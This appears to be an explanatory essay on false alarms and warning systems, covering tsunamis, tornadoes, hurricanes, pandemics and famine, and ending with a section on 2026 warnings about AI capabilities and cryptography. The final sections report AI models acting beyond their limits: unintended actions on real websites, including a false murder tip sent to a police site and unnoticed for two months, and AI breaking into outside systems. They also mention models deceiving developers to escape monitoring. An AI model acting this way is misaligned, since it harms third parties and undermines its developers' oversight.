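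National centres can make different decisions about the same tsunami. After the Kamchatka earthquake, Japan first issued an advisory for waves of up to 1 metre, then raised it to a warning about an hour later, after the magnitude estimate had risen. Chile, on the far side of the Pacific, evacuated about 1.4 million people from its coast. These differences can be reasonable because countries differ in their beaches, seawalls, roads and memories of past disasters, and Chilean officials had more reason than most to fear underreacting.

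The arrangement also lets people with local gauges decide when to give the all-clear. In June 2026 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck the southern Philippines, and the country's seismology institute recorded waves of up to 1.48 metres. It cancelled its warning after finding only minor disturbances over two hours of observation, GMA Network reported. The Pacific centre separately announced that the threat had largely passed, according to AP's *Pacific Tsunami Warning Center says tsunami threat largely passes after Philippine quake* (2026). In October, authorities in Vanuatu told people on the coast to move to higher ground after a magnitude 6.9 earthquake, and the warning was over within hours, Mid-Day's *Vanuatu earthquake* (2026) reports.

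The weakness is that a national or local office must have staff awake and able to interpret the forecast. If they misread it, they can also raise an alarm the forecasters did not intend, as happened in Washington state in November 2026.

### Alarms with no danger behind them

Equipment faults cause some false alarms. Japan has an automated system that detects an earthquake's first vibrations and sends alerts seconds before the strongest shaking. On 1 August 2016, electrical noise disturbed a single seismometer, and the system reported an earthquake of about magnitude 9 under Tokyo Bay although the ground had not moved. The report reached railway companies and some phone apps, and several railways briefly stopped their trains. The agency cancelled it within seconds. Most of the public received no alert, because Japan sends the general alert only when at least two stations detect the shaking.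 Waiting for a second station delays the alert slightly but filters out faults confined to one instrument.

In May 2018 a routine test by the Palmer centre went out to the public as a live tsunami warning. The centre had coded the message correctly, but a system further along the chain shortened it and dropped the test code, according to Insurance Journal. Earlier that week, an official in Washington state had sent a false tsunami warning to Clallam County while testing a phone app.

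Clallam County had another false alarm on 29 November 2026, when Washington's emergency managers sounded all 121 tsunami sirens on the state's coast in response to the Aleutian earthquake. The Palmer centre had issued a warning only for the Aleutians. Cars jammed the roads out of Ocean Shores, a town of about 8,000, and one resident told KIRO 7 that people had driven on the wrong side of the road and fought over places in the queue (*False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities*, 2026). The emergency line for Grays Harbor County, which includes the town, received more than 900 calls in 90 minutes.

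The state quickly accepted responsibility. OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) reports that the state's spokeswoman, Karina Shagren, said staff had seen the warning and set off the sirens "before fully understanding" it. The first bulletin described the danger to Washington as still under evaluation. Earlier in 2026, the National Tsunami Hazard Mitigation Program had made it a high priority to clarify or drop that phrase and to standardise the rules for sounding sirens. Washington's own tsunami staff had led the work. Nobody has shown that the phrase caused the mistake.

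Washington requires at least two people on duty to read a bulletin together before sounding the sirens, according to The Sequim Post's *False Tsunami Alarm Exposes Gap in Washington's Emergency Warning Procedures* (2026). The state is still reviewing whether staff did so before the false alarm. The rule resembles Japan's two-station test but offers weaker protection, because two colleagues can easily misread an unclear sentence in the same way, while two seismometers kilometres apart are unlikely to pick up the same electrical noise. A telephone call to the Palmer centre would have been a more independent check.

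Staff could have waited for the Palmer centre's third message, which ruled out a threat to Washington 67 minutes after the earthquake. If it had confirmed a threat, they would still have had hours to evacuate people. Even after a magnitude 9.2 earthquake near Kodiak Island, which is much closer than the western Aleutians, the coast would have more than three hours. The state's procedures put speed first, which suits an earthquake off Washington's own coast, where the first waves could arrive within half an hour. Separate procedures for near and distant earthquakes would let staff wait for more information when there is time.

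The state also had no procedure for telling people that the sirens had sounded by mistake. Clallam County's own emergency managers learned of the alarm by hearing it. They needed official confirmation that there was no threat before they could send an all-clear, and the sheriff's office posted one at 8.23 p.m., over an hour after the first bulletin. Washington has since made temporary changes to its procedures. Writing a cancellation message in advance, for the same staff to send through the same sirens and phones, would cost almost nothing. It would also help with ordinary false alarms, since any warning based on a six-minute estimate may need correcting within the hour.

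## Whether false alarms make people stop responding

The people who raced out of Ocean Shores in November 2026 may be slower to leave the next time the sirens sound. Emergency managers often fear this cry-wolf effect, and Roulston and Smith assume it in their model. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note from the UCL Warning Research Centre, treats it as established, stating that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective at prompting action over time. But the evidence is mixed. Some studies find more deaths where false alarms are common, while others find that people hardly notice how many warnings are false.

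### Tornado warnings in the United States

American tornado warnings provide the most data, because forecasters issue them often and about three in four are false. A warning counts as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, using a regression to allow for other differences. When the local ratio was one standard deviation higher, roughly the usual gap between an area and the average, a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more. The result held for ratios measured over different areas and periods.

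This is the strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect, but it is indirect. Casualty figures don't show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it, and areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways the regression didn't control for.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, and completed 804 interviews about what people had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. They estimated that a ratio 10 percentage points higher cut the odds of acting by about 18 per cent, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39 per cent. But each event came from one county, so the study compares only 17 counties, and its evidence about the effect is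 weaker than 804 interviews would suggest. Only 11 per cent of the households they tried to reach took part.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger online survey of 4,162 adults in 12 south-eastern states, found no such effect. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a past warning. But the average county had only about 13 warnings in the five years counted, so a single tornado could change its ratio by 8 points. A measure this noisy can easily hide a modest effect.

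Forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. This reduces false alarms, but forecasters also miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper he saw merit in fewer false alarms. But he and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice had about equal effects on casualties, which suggests little net gain.

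### Hurricanes that missed South Carolina

In July and September 1996, South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for hurricanes Bertha and Fran. Both storms turned and came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) describes a survey that Dow and Susan Cutter carried out at shop entrances in Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach less than two weeks after Fran. Of the 271 residents surveyed, 42 per cent had evacuated for Bertha and 60 per cent for Fran.

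Fran was the stronger storm, so the increase doesn't prove that the first evacuation left people's trust intact. The reasons people gave are more informative. About a fifth said they would not leave for another hurricane, but only a few of them blamed false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, and 81 per cent of this group had stayed for both storms.

Officials had less influence on residents than the forecasts did. Nearly half of the residents said that whether they left next time would depend on circumstances such as the storm's strength and path, and fewer than 2 per cent of these mentioned orders from the governor or local officials. Residents relied more on television, especially the Weather Channel. Dow concluded that "crying wolf" played only a minor part in decisions to evacuate but that officials had lost credibility. The evidence for lost credibility is weaker, because nobody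 had asked the same residents about officials before 1996.

Three years later, Hurricane Floyd approached with winds that had reached 155 miles an hour. *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd* (Dow and Cutter, 2000) reports a follow-up survey of 123 residents of Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach. Hurricanes had narrowly missed the county four times in three years, and officials had advised most of the group to evacuate at least five times in their lives. Still, 84 per cent evacuated for Floyd, compared with 38 per cent for Bertha and 46 per cent for Fran. People who agree to a follow-up survey are probably more worried about hurricanes than their neighbours, and a random telephone survey put the county's evacuation rate for Floyd at 62 per cent. Neither rate suggests that people had stopped responding to warnings.

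### A game about icy roads

In a laboratory, researchers can change the number of false alarms and keep everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to play the manager of a road maintenance company. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so the cost-loss rule was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 per cent. Students received advice on whether to salt from a computer aid, whose threshold for recommending salt differed between groups. Some students also saw the probability of freezing.

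| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Advice to salt, out of 60 nights | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Trust in forecasts (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students with the aid followed its advice no more often than students without it would have done on their own judgement. The group with the most false alarms trusted the forecasts least and complied less than the group with the 20 per cent threshold. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that the researchers called this the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, though a moderate one.

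The result may exaggerate the effect of false alarms alone. An aid that advises salting on 56 nights out of 60 gives its user almost no information, which is a good reason to ignore it. The highest threshold also did badly, although it produced the fewest false alarms. Students probably salted on cold nights when the aid advised against it.

The game also tested a higher threshold, the remedy that follows from Roulston and Smith's model. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent did not significantly change compliance or the quality of decisions. Showing students the probability helped more, cutting the expected cost by about $50 a night, compared with a difference of about $44 between the best and worst thresholds. Students who saw a forecast of "30 per cent" followed by a mild night could tell that the forecast had not necessarily been wrong.

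### Why the results differ

People seem to be poor judges of how often false alarms happen. Lim and colleagues' respondents guessed that 39 per cent of local tornado warnings were false, but the true average in their counties was about 87 per cent. The guesses did not correlate with the actual ratios. Trainor and colleagues found the same mismatch, and almost two-thirds of the people they interviewed rated false alarms as very rare or non-existent in their area.

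It is therefore puzzling that the actual false alarm ratio predicted behaviour in their study. People may lose the habit of sheltering without being able to say how many warnings were false, or they may copy neighbours who don't take shelter. After a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service concluded that residents had become desensitised to sirens. But counties with high false alarm ratios could also differ in some way that nobody measured, and 17 counties are too few to rule that out.

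Many people don't regard a near miss as a mistake. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition of a false alarm, 41 per cent described an event that failed to develop as forecast, often accepting that the warning had been reasonable. Another 35 per cent described a warning that nobody should have issued. So the same harmless storm can damage trust in one household and not in the next. Lim and colleagues found that relief and gratitude rose sharply when a warning proved false, while anger did not change. About 58 per cent of their respondents said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow the next warning, although survey answers are a weak guide to what people do during a real warning.

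Residents of South Carolina could see on television that the hurricane had turned away, but a faulty siren gives people no such explanation. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington state, residents stopped going to the evacuation site after repeated false alarms, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Studies of warning systems in cars also suggest that drivers tolerate false alarms better when they can tell what caused them. If this is right, the mistaken sirens in Ocean Shores will damage trust more than the Kamchatka evacuation did in Hawaii. Wiens, a columnist in Honolulu, argues that Hawaii's alerts are not false alarms, because the danger behind them is real, but expects the mild waves of 2025 to encourage people who already ignore the alerts.

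Even a small loss of trust can be expensive. If one false alarm made 5 per cent fewer people leave before a disaster like Hawaii's in 1946, the resulting expected loss of life would be valued at about $110 million, as much as the evacuation cost. The true loss is probably lower, because decades may pass before the next destructive tsunami and people forget false alarms over time. A warning centre should still include some loss of trust in *C*, the cost of acting, and can reduce that loss by explaining why the danger didn't arrive.

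### Floods and tsunamis in Japan

A survey of 997 people in Kyushu, in southern Japan, found a similar pattern for flood warnings. The actual false alarm ratio in a municipality was not significantly related to the ratio its residents perceived, but people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate.

In the American south-east, Lim and colleagues found the reverse: people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to report taking shelter. The cause may run the other way, since someone who goes down to the basement for every warning has more reason to remember the times when no tornado came. People who thought the warnings accurate were also more likely to shelter, which suggests that the survey partly measured how much attention people paid to warnings in general.

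In February 2010, after an earthquake in Chile, the Japan Meteorological Agency forecast tsunami waves of up to 3 metres on Japan's north-eastern coast. The largest measured about 1.2 metres, and the agency apologised. A year later its first forecast for Iwate was again 3 metres, which was too low. Residents who remembered 2010 had some reason to discount the new forecast, but nobody has shown how many did.

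There is better evidence that the low forecast discouraged people behind seawalls from leaving promptly. In a survey of survivors in Iwate and Miyagi, a seawall higher than the forecast wave reduced the likelihood of prompt evacuation by 30 per cent. In another survey, only 57 per cent of residents had left immediately, even after violent shaking and a rapid warning. In Hawaii in 1960, 41 per cent of the people who recognised the warning responded to it. Many people stay for reasons unconnected with false alarms, so they would still need persuading even if the system had a perfect record.

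### The 2009 influenza pandemic

Institutions can also become wary after a false alarm, because their officials remember the criticism. In April 2009, as a new strain of H1N1 influenza spread in Mexico and the United States, WHO declared its first international emergency. It declared a pandemic on 11 June. Governments bought large quantities of vaccine, some under contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about 6 million people.

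Most patients had a mild illness, and critics accused WHO of raising a false alarm to benefit drug companies. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor who led the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called it a "false pandemic". In June 2010 a report to the assembly criticised WHO's secrecy and the waste of public money. The medical journal BMJ found that some experts who had helped write WHO's earlier advice on stockpiling antiviral drugs had received money from the manufacturers, and that WHO had not published these ties. WHO had also kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret, saying this would protect them from outside pressure.

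In 2011, a review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health expert, found no evidence of wrongdoing by WHO and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence that commercial interests influenced its decisions. WHO had set up the review itself, so its critics had some reason to discount this finding. But the committee criticised WHO for failing to disclose conflicts of interest promptly, for keeping the names of its emergency committee's members secret, and for lacking a consistent measure of how severe the 2009 H1N1 pandemic was.

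Much of the dispute arose because WHO's pandemic phases described how widely a virus had spread, while most people understood "pandemic" to mean that it would kill very large numbers. Judged by spread, the warning was correct. The case resembles a tsunami warning followed by a half-metre wave, except that the harm was larger than it first appeared. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated that the virus killed about 284,000 people in its first year (range 152,000 to 575,000). Most of those who died were under 65, whereas seasonal influenza mainly kills older people.

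Several scholars of global health have argued that the criticism WHO received after 2009 made it slower to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014. This is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. The officials' recorded worries were about diplomacy and economic damage, and WHO had cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half, which could also explain a slow response. From 2013 onwards, WHO declined several times to declare an emergency over MERS, a respiratory disease in the Middle East, but it declared one over polio in May 2014, three months before Ebola. It probably would not have done so if it had become afraid of all alarms. The experience of 2009 may have made officials more cautious about new epidemics in particular, but we can't separate that effect from the other possible causes using one slow declaration.

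### Somalia in 2011 and 2017

In 2011, donors failed to act on a warning about Somalia that proved correct. From August 2010, FEWS NET and a UN-run food security unit warned that poor rains were likely to cause a crisis. By March 2011 they were warning that famine was possible if the next rains also failed. The rains failed, and the UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July. Large-scale aid arrived only after the declaration, and many people had already died by then. Researchers later estimated that there were about 258,000 excess deaths in total, more than half of them among children under five.

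Donors waited mainly for reasons other than distrust of forecasts. The Islamist armed group al-Shabaab controlled most of southern Somalia and had expelled or threatened many aid agencies. The World Food Programme had suspended work in much of the area in January 2010. American officials feared that food would reach al-Shabaab, and aid workers feared prosecution under counter-terrorism law if it did. US aid to Somalia fell from about $237 million in 2008 to about $29 million in 2010.

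Somalia had also been in crisis for so long that high malnutrition seemed normal. This resembles a cry-wolf effect, though the earlier warnings had mostly been right. Rob Bailey of the think tank Chatham House argued in 2012 that officials who spend money on a famine that doesn't come risk blame at home, while those who wait for proof seldom do. In the cost-loss rule, the donor's minister bears *C* while Somali families bear *L*.

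After more failed rains, FEWS NET and the UN unit warned in January 2017 that famine was possible again. Donors gave money within weeks, and by midyear agencies were reaching more than 3 million people a month, many of them with cash. No famine followed, though researchers estimate about 45,000 excess deaths in 2017 and the first half of 2018, roughly a sixth of the toll in 2011.

Early money probably saved many lives, but it wasn't the only difference from 2011. Al-Shabaab had lost the main towns, so hungry people could reach aid more easily and traders could move imported food. Mobile phone payments had spread, which let agencies send help without lorries. Donors also remembered 2011. The 2017 response depended on officials who had seen the harm caused by waiting, so it might not be repeated every time.

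### Releasing money by rule

Aid agencies have tried to make early action depend less on the courage of particular officials. In schemes known as anticipatory action, the parties agree on a threshold, a plan and a sum of money before the danger appears. When the forecast passes the threshold, the fund pays out without another meeting about whether the evidence is good enough.

The idea was tested in Bangladesh in July 2020. When forecasts of severe flooding on the Jamuna river passed the agreed threshold, the UN's emergency fund released about $5 million within hours. The World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households, most of them before the flood peaked. Economists compared these households with similar ones that received nothing. The households that got the cash were 36 per cent less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood, and three months later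 they were still eating better and had borrowed less at high cost. The study shows that the cash helped, but it provides less evidence of how much of the benefit came from paying early, since the comparison households got no payment.

The false alarms in such a scheme are less wasteful than an empty evacuation, because poor families can use the money anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that $10 million in cash does $25 million of good if a drought comes and $6 million if it doesn't. Paying early is worthwhile when

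25*p* + 6(1 − *p*) > 10,

or when the chance of drought, *p*, is above about 21 per cent. If the money did no good without a drought, the threshold would be 40 per cent.

A fixed rule can also miss a disaster. Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, before the drought of 2015 and 2016. The agency's model assumed that farmers had planted a slow-growing maize, but many had planted a faster-growing variety that was vulnerable to drought at a different time. The model therefore estimated little damage and triggered no payment, although more than 6 million people needed food aid. After a review, the agency paid about $8 million, months late.

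The World Bank's pandemic insurance had a similar flaw. It could pay for Ebola only once the disease had killed at least 20 people in a second country, so it paid nothing for the 2018 to 2020 epidemic in Congo, which killed more than 2,200 people, almost all within the country. A scheme could reduce such misses by letting experts release money even when the threshold has not been reached, while letting no one block a payment when it has.

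Triggers also need data and a donor who has already committed the money. If a trigger relies on FEWS NET's forecasts, a pause in those forecasts, like the one in August 2026, disables it. The UN's emergency fund made early payments for Somalia of about $15 million in 2020 and $20 million in 2021, but these were small compared with the needs during the long drought that followed. Somalia came close to famine in 2022, and the drought killed an estimated 43,000 people that year.

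### Somalia in late 2026

In 2026, analysts again gave Somalia plenty of warning. In April the IPC reported a risk of famine in the farming district of Burhakaba. Agencies increased health and nutrition aid there, and acute malnutrition fell from 37.1 per cent in April to 22.6 per cent in August. The IPC attributes much of the improvement to the targeted response and better food supplies. The rains were also better than the forecast's worst case, so it is hard to say how much the aid achieved alone.

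There was little money to repeat this elsewhere. FAO and WFP's *Hunger Hotspots* (2026) estimates that aid for food in the world's crises fell by 59 per cent between 2022 and 2025, while the share of people in the places analysed who faced severe hunger doubled. In Somalia, agencies planned to reach about 411,500 people with food aid between July and September, 8 per cent of the 5.1 million in crisis or worse. From October to December, the IPC expected food aid to reach less than 0.5 per cent of the population, fewer than 100,000 people. Funding cuts had also closed 233 nutrition sites and 380 health facilities.

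The severe floods feared in Baidoa did not come, so donors who had not paid for food aid avoided the worst consequence of waiting, even though millions of Somalis were still in crisis. When the next famine warning arrives, a finance ministry that remembers only the outcome may regard the September warning as a false alarm.

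## How warnings about dangerous AI capabilities are made in 2026

The company that built an AI model usually tests it for dangerous capabilities, sets the threshold, decides whether the model has crossed it and chooses what to publish. No body like FEWS NET or the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issues warnings about dangerous AI. Governments and outside researchers mostly take part when a company invites them. The first laws that require companies to report took effect only in 2025 and 2026.

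### From a test to a warning

A warning usually starts with a capability evaluation, a test of whether an AI model can do something dangerous. Testers may ask the model to break into a practice network, or compare how well novices plan a biological experiment with and without its help. The developer's own staff run most of these tests. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and non-profit groups such as METR also test some models, usually with the developer's cooperation.

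Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has used them to look for flaws in encryption. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

A successful attack shows that a model has the capability, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have given the model too little time or the wrong tools. A poor score, like a negative result from the laboratory in Bunia, rules out only what the test could detect.

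The developer then compares the results with its own threshold. In the framework that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in April 2025, a model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff have to judge whether test scores show either level of capability, because the framework has no simple number like the IPC's two deaths per 10,000 people a day.

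A company may act without being sure that a model has passed the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The cost-loss rule supports that decision, since the burden of filters is small compared with the harm of such an attack. The announcement was a precaution, so anyone who counts it as a prediction of harm will wrongly record a false alarm.

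Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of staff reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Delay costs the company sales, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Governments that hide outbreaks face a similar choice.

Companies usually publish their test results in a "system card" on the day they release the model, which gives the public no lead time. A warning comes earlier only if the company tells a government privately or publishes before release. Outside checks, if they happen, come last.

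### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it sets out how companies can meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Illinois also has a law on advanced AI that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

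| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, police or another public safety body | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
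| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

These deadlines apply only to incidents that have already happened. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", and injuries or deaths that result from someone stealing or tampering with a model or from its developer losing control of it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has grown. A company therefore has no incident to report if a test shows that its model can break widely used encryption.

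SB 53 also has rules that could lead to a warning before any harm occurs. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use only internally, normally every three months, but only officials who need to know can see these internal-use summaries. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only a few kinds of danger, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A mathematical weakness in encryption doesn't clearly fit any of them. The EU code is broader, because companies that sign it must send the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models before selling it in the EU.

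Because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, it did not apply when AI models broke into real outside systems in the summer of 2026 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote both bills, thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to influence AI rules in the rest of the United States and abroad.

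It is too early to say whether companies report on time. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report on critical safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027. Until then, the public won't know how many reports, if any, the state has received.

### Published results on lattice cryptography

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which protects data with hard math problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST, the US standards agency, chose it for standards meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's model found a faster quantum attack on some of these problems, along with results that support the security of other lattice systems. A computer program had checked the proofs step by step.

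Such a check shows that the mathematics is right, but not how much it matters for the encryption people use. Anthropic had sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, on 16 November. That two-week head start let the panel publish its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day that Anthropic published the results.

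The panel's explanation is based on how the attacker's work grows as the system gets larger. In the best earlier attacks, the work grows roughly as 2^(*cn*), where *n* is the size of each building block and *c* is a constant, so doubling *n* squares the work. In Anthropic's attack, it grows roughly as *n*^(*c* log *n*), with logarithms to base 2, if the number of blocks stays the same. When this work is written as a power of two, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the exponent from 64*c* to 81*c*, a rise of about 27 per cent, compared with 100 per cent in the earlier attacks.

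Making the blocks larger therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed. But NIST's standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by using more blocks. The panel estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 steps on a quantum computer, even against the weakest versions of these standards. Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms.

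The panel expected others to improve the attack but recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break existing systems with far less effort. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and was still confident in its standards. Ryan (2026) also explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results did not break lattice cryptography.

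*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that some security experts still criticised Anthropic for the announcement, pointing out that practical quantum computers are years away. Anthropic had itself stated that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems, and *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) presented them in much the same way. Nobody had shown an error in the results, so the complaint was about the attention they received. The warning was accurate about a distant danger, but readers who skipped the explanation could easily think the danger was immediate.

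The panel also asked AI companies to share which systems their models had failed to break and how much effort went into the attempts. Companies have little reason to publish such failures, but without these reports outsiders can't tell whether a system withstood a serious attack or whether nobody tried to break it.

### Weaknesses the companies would not name

Two days after the lattice results, the NSA (the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to the new standards. The agencies did not say which algorithms were affected, and outsiders did not at first know whether they meant the lattice results.

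*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, spoke to journalists about the threat on 3 December. He said that the discovery was new and valid, and that it was separate from Anthropic's research and concerned other algorithms. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries.

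| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in cryptography in use |
|---|---|---|
| First public warning | Anthropic, 30 November | US agencies, 2 December |
| Who saw the findings early | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government, then Britain's |
| Published evidence | Papers with computer-checked proofs | None |
| Outside assessment | The cryptographers' panel and NIST, with reasons | Britain's cyber agency, without details |

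Britain's confirmation makes it very unlikely that the discovery was invented or trivial. But Whitehouse's agency learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and he did not say whether British staff had checked the mathematics. The public has to take the discovery on trust, unlike the panel's reasoning about lattices, which anyone can test.

Announcing the danger without revealing the method is a reasonable compromise. Publishing a working attack on encryption in use could help criminals and spies before banks and websites have changed their systems. But two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may find them too, and staying silent would have left those systems exposed.

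"No immediate threat" and "move immediately" sound contradictory, and the combination confused people, as Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports. They are compatible because spies can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this. If data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption will take *y* years and a practical attack is *z* years away, there is a problem when

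*x* + *y* > *z*.

With *x* = 10, *y* = 5 and *z* = 12, anything sent between years two and five of the replacement will still need to be secret when the attack arrives. Starting the replacement only once the threat is clear would therefore be too late. The officials could have explained this in a sentence or two without naming any algorithm.

Organisations responded to the warning with different deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its target of the end of 2030 for the most important systems. The companies may just be able to move faster, but people without access to the evidence could not tell whether the companies were also more worried.

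### Guesswork and the NSA's role

Cryptographers began working out what the warning meant from its wording. The NSA had told operators to find and remove several methods that it does not approve for government use. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, published on the day of the announcement, Valsorda (2026) inferred from that list that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of encryption methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The guidance did not say that anyone had broken these curves.

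Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that RSA, another common method, was also affected, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the advisories. NIST's statement did not settle the matter, because its assurance seems to cover only the published lattice work. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take down important systems. The secrecy also protected less than the agencies may have intended, since a skilled attacker could read the same list and know where to start.

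The NSA's control may also outlast this warning. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources and carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a "first look" at significant findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly defended the government's role in deciding who sees such research.

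The objection is that the NSA's two jobs can conflict. It protects American systems, but it also breaks foreign codes, which unfixed weaknesses make easier. Nothing public suggests that the agency delayed the December warning for that reason. One of the sources told Reuters that Anthropic had paused its work in October. If a discovery prompted the pause, at least a month passed before the public warning. The agencies may have needed that time to prepare guidance, or they may have used it for something else. Outsiders can't check because the companies withheld the dates. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies will do the research anyway. If so, a pause in America would shorten defenders' lead time.

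### A false tip and a disputed all-clear

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. Anthropic disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions by its models on real websites. Fortune reported that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact of the models' actions minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

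Two months is four times the 15 days SB 53 allows, but that limit would almost certainly not have applied, because nobody was hurt and a false tip is far from a catastrophe. The 15 days also start only when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report very late without breaking the rule. Stricter deadlines would do little to shorten the delay before discovery. The delay did almost no harm here because the false tip was minor, but the incident shows that a model could act on a public website for weeks without its developer noticing.

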